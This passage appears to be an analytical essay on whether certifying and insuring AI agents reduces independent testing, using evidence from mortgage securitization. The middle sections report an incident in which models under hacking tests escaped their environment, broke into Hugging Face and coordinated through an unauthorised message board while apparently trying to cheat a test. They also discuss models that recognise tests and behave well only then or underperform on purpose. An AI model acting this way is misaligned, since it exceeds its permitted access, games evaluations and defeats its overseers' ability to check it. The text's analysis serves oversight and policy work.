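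Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, object that lenders used a credit score of 620 as a cutoff before investors did. They trace the cutoff to underwriting guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. Lenders following the guidelines screened applicants below 620 more carefully, which would make loans just above 620 default more often than loans just below it, whether or not anyone planned to sell them. The data support this explanation: lenders changed their screening at credit-score cutoffs even where the chance of selling the loan did not change. They conclude that researchers cannot use the cutoffs to determine how securitization affected lending standards.

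Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, used wider data that included loans banks kept. They again found an effect on subprime loans with little documentation, and the effect appeared in things that lenders did not report. If that is right, lenders kept up the checks that investors could see and relaxed the others.

Bubb and Kaufman's objection to the 620 evidence is strong, but in their alternative account a public signal also displaced private checking. Lenders, they argue, looked less closely at applicants whose credit scores were above a published threshold. That may have been sensible, since borrowers with higher scores are safer on average and each check costs money. The lenders saved that money and accepted a few more defaults. Whether the same trade makes sense for a buyer of AI agents depends on how bad the missed failures are.

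### How certificates could reduce scrutiny of AI agents

The claims in this section are all inferences from the lending evidence and from people's incentives. There appear to be no published counts of how many buyers stopped testing an agent, or how many researchers developers turned away, because the agent had a certificate.

Testing budgets are the most likely place for cuts. If the property firm has set aside $3,000 to test emergency calls, a manager looking for savings will ask why the firm should repeat work that an auditor has done. Each firm that skips its test slightly reduces protection for itself and for the vendor's other customers. Suppose 1,000 firms use an agent, 50 of them test it, and each test has a 1% chance of exposing a rare flaw, which the firm then reports to the vendor. The chance that at least one firm finds the flaw is about 40%. If half of the 50 stop testing because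 the agent has earned a certificate, that chance falls to about 22%.

Outside researchers could lose access to developers' non-public information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers of the most advanced models give outsiders this access, they usually do so under private contracts and have a lot of influence over when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. A developer that already pays an accredited auditor has a respectable reason to refuse an academic who asks for the same access. The academic may have been the only one planning to study whether agents cooperate against instructions, which no insurer asked the auditor to check. The paper recommends legal protection for researchers who study these systems in good faith. This would help those who can work from the public product but would not force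 a developer to open its records.

Evidence against a certified agent could also be less useful in court. Suppose a researcher shows that the property firm's agent mistakes carbon monoxide alarms for low batteries. An injured tenant could normally use the study to show carelessness. Under Ohio's bill, the study would help her only if it helped prove something worse, such as hiding a known weakness from the verifier. Lawyers would have less reason to pay for such studies. A researcher could restore some of the study's usefulness by sending the result to the vendor, which could no longer say that it didn't know about the flaw. Connecticut's law weakens such evidence less, partly because it keeps verification out of the state's own enforcement cases.

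### A certificate that stays while permissions grow

A buyer can also keep relying on a certificate after giving the agent powers that nobody tested. Suppose the property firm's agent was certified when it could read leases, book repairs and draft refunds, and an employee approved each refund before any money moved.

The agent drafts 20 refunds a night, averaging $80 each, and gets one in 200 wrong, or one every ten nights. The employee catches 95% of these mistakes, so a wrong refund goes out about once every 200 nights.

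After six quiet months, the firm's manager decides that the approvals are a waste of time. The agent is certified and insured, and tenants have hardly complained. The manager changes a setting so that the agent sends refunds itself. Three months later, contractors complain about slow paperwork, so the manager also lets the agent update the bank details the firm uses to pay them. Suppose there is now a 1 in 10,000 chance each night that a fraudster tricks the agent into diverting the month's $40,000 payment.

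| What the agent may do | Mistaken refunds sent | Expected loss per night | Largest single loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds for approval | One every 200 nights | $0.40 | $100 |
| Send refunds of up to $100 | One every 10 nights | $8 | $100 |
| Send refunds and change bank details | One every 10 nights | $12 | $40,000 |

The expected loss has risen thirtyfold and the largest loss four-hundredfold, although the underlying model is the same and the certificate is still valid. The customer changed the settings, so AIUC's quarterly retests would not reveal the change if AIUC ran them on the version the vendor had certified.

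The insurer would not notice either, because the firm's policy has a $50,000 deductible and even the diverted payment would fall below it. After a year without claims, the insurer might offer a discount, and the manager could take it as proof that the extra permissions were safe.

The firm removed the employee's check, which had been producing better evidence than the certificate. In six months the employee reviewed about 3,600 drafts, of which about 18 were wrong. If the manager had counted the corrections in the approval log, the firm would have known the agent's error rate on the firm's refunds before removing the check. The firm would still have had no evidence of how well the agent would handle bank details, because the agent had never handled them.

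It would help if audit findings stated the assumptions they rest on and lapsed automatically when those assumptions stopped being true, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A certificate for the property firm's agent could list the actions it covers, and the vendor's software could warn the manager that switching off approvals would end the cover. The firm might switch them off anyway, but it could no longer cite the certificate as the reason.

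*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, makes the general point that an agent can do more harm when it has more access and its task has higher stakes. A badge shows neither the agent's access nor the stakes of its task, and these are what managers change most readily once an agent seems to be doing well.

### What investigators look for and claims leave out

An insurer's claims record shows when somebody lost money and how much the insurer paid. To judge how much autonomy an agent should have, people also need to know what it tried to do, what stopped it, and whether it would try again with better tools.

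In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when the models escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models were trying to cheat on the test. The immediate consequences were limited. OpenAI disclosed the incident, but no law required it to, because state laws on serious AI incidents apply only when an incident risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

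A claims record might contain only the cost of cleaning up Hugging Face's systems, or nothing if nobody claimed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents coordinating a hack over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, worked on the investigation with a contractor from Redwood Research, another such organisation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discusses some of the same problems, including tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop and gaps in the safeguards on internal tests.

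A developer needs that kind of knowledge to prevent the next incident, and it would have been just as valuable if the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, although a failed attempt produces no insurance claim. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening inside the company for a while. An insurer that learned only about losses would have treated those months as free of incidents.

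The incident also happened before any customer was involved. A certificate for a finished product, or an insurance policy for the firm that uses it, would not normally cover tests inside the developer's laboratory. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally.

Scrutiny by testing has a serious weakness of its own, because AI models increasingly recognise tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the institute's testing, a recent model very often considered whether it might be in a test. As O'Brien explains in *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test can behave more safely than it would in real use, or hide a dangerous skill by performing badly.

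More tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose an agent does something harmful in one real task in 100, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises none of 1,000 tests, it has almost no chance of passing them all. If it recognises 90% of them, only 100 tests can expose it, and it has a 37% chance of a perfect score. If it recognises 99%, only 10 tests can expose it and the chance rises to 90%, but a certificate based on the perfect score would still list 1,000 tests.

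The institute's finding makes a clean test result weaker evidence than it used to be. A model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily behave differently, however, and the finding doesn't show that the agents now answering tenants' calls are hiding anything. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that the problem gets harder to detect as models become more capable, and that outside evaluators need deeper access, such as the ability to read a model's reasoning or look at its internal activity. This requires the developer's cooperation, so it is the kind of scrutiny that a developer with a certificate could most easily refuse.

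### Why insurance could bring more scrutiny

There is also a strong case that a certificate increases scrutiny, because most buyers do little testing themselves. A landlord with 200 flats has no AI engineers. If it would otherwise have bought the agent after watching a sales demonstration, a certificate adds thousands of test attacks and displaces nothing. In the example with 1,000 firms, 50 would have tested the agent. Even if half of those stop, the certificate still makes the flaw more likely to be found as long as the certifier has a better than 22% chance of finding it. A specialist could easily beat that for a common kind of attack, but has no chance of finding a failure outside the certificate's scope. Whether a certificate makes a failure more likely to be found can therefore depend on the failure.

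Insurers may also pay for tests that nobody else would fund. Suppose a $200,000 study would find a flaw that costs each of 1,000 firms an average of $500 a year. No firm would pay $200,000 to save $500 a year, but an insurer that covers those losses for all 1,000 could save $500,000 a year. It could also insist that the vendor fix the flaw, which a single small customer rarely can. Fire and car insurers paid for shared testing for much the same reason. However, an insurer saves money only on losses it covers, so it would gain little by studying a catastrophe like System B's.

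Claims have one advantage over tests. They come from ordinary use, so an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test can still produce them. If insurers pooled their records and asked customers to report near misses as well as losses, they could notice patterns that no single buyer would see. To catch cases like the property firm's diverted payment, they would have to lower the deductible or ask for reports of losses below it.

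Brundage and colleagues go further and count shared assessment as a benefit in itself. Most organisations would do a poor job of evaluating an advanced AI system alone, so they could rely on independent audits instead. Auditors who work with several developers can compare them and spread good practice. British and American government testers have already found problems that developers fixed before release, which is some evidence that outside testing improves safety.

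Some of the paper's many co-authors, including Trout and Dattani of AIUC and Bri Treece of Fathom, have an interest in this market. But others work at METR and Apollo Research, and another, Weil, criticises the idea of letting developers hire their own verifiers. The paper also recommends much more assurance than today's certificates provide. It sets out four levels and treats the best current practice as the lowest. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

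The paper supports shared assessment that goes deeper than buyers could go themselves. It gives less support to a buyer who skips an inexpensive test of its own leases because a vendor has a badge. Brundage and colleagues say that audits of developers should accompany assessments of how each system works in its setting.

Public and private testing can even make each other more useful. If a certificate's report shows that AIUC tested thoroughly for data leaks but didn't test refunds, the property firm can spend its whole $3,000 on testing refunds. The earlier calculation, in which each unit of public precision displaced one unit of private testing, applies only when both cover the same risk. A detailed report helps a buyer find gaps in the testing, whereas a buyer who sees only a badge can easily assume there are none.

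Insurers could find out which effect is larger. Many already send applicants questionnaires and could add questions about how many tests the applicant ran on its own agent, what those tests covered, and who approves the agent's actions. If firms cut their testing or approvals in the year after their vendor earned a certificate, while similar firms with uncertified vendors did not, that would be the first direct evidence of crowding out for AI. Brundage and colleagues already recommend that insurers help pay for public research on audit quality, and this study would be a cheap addition.
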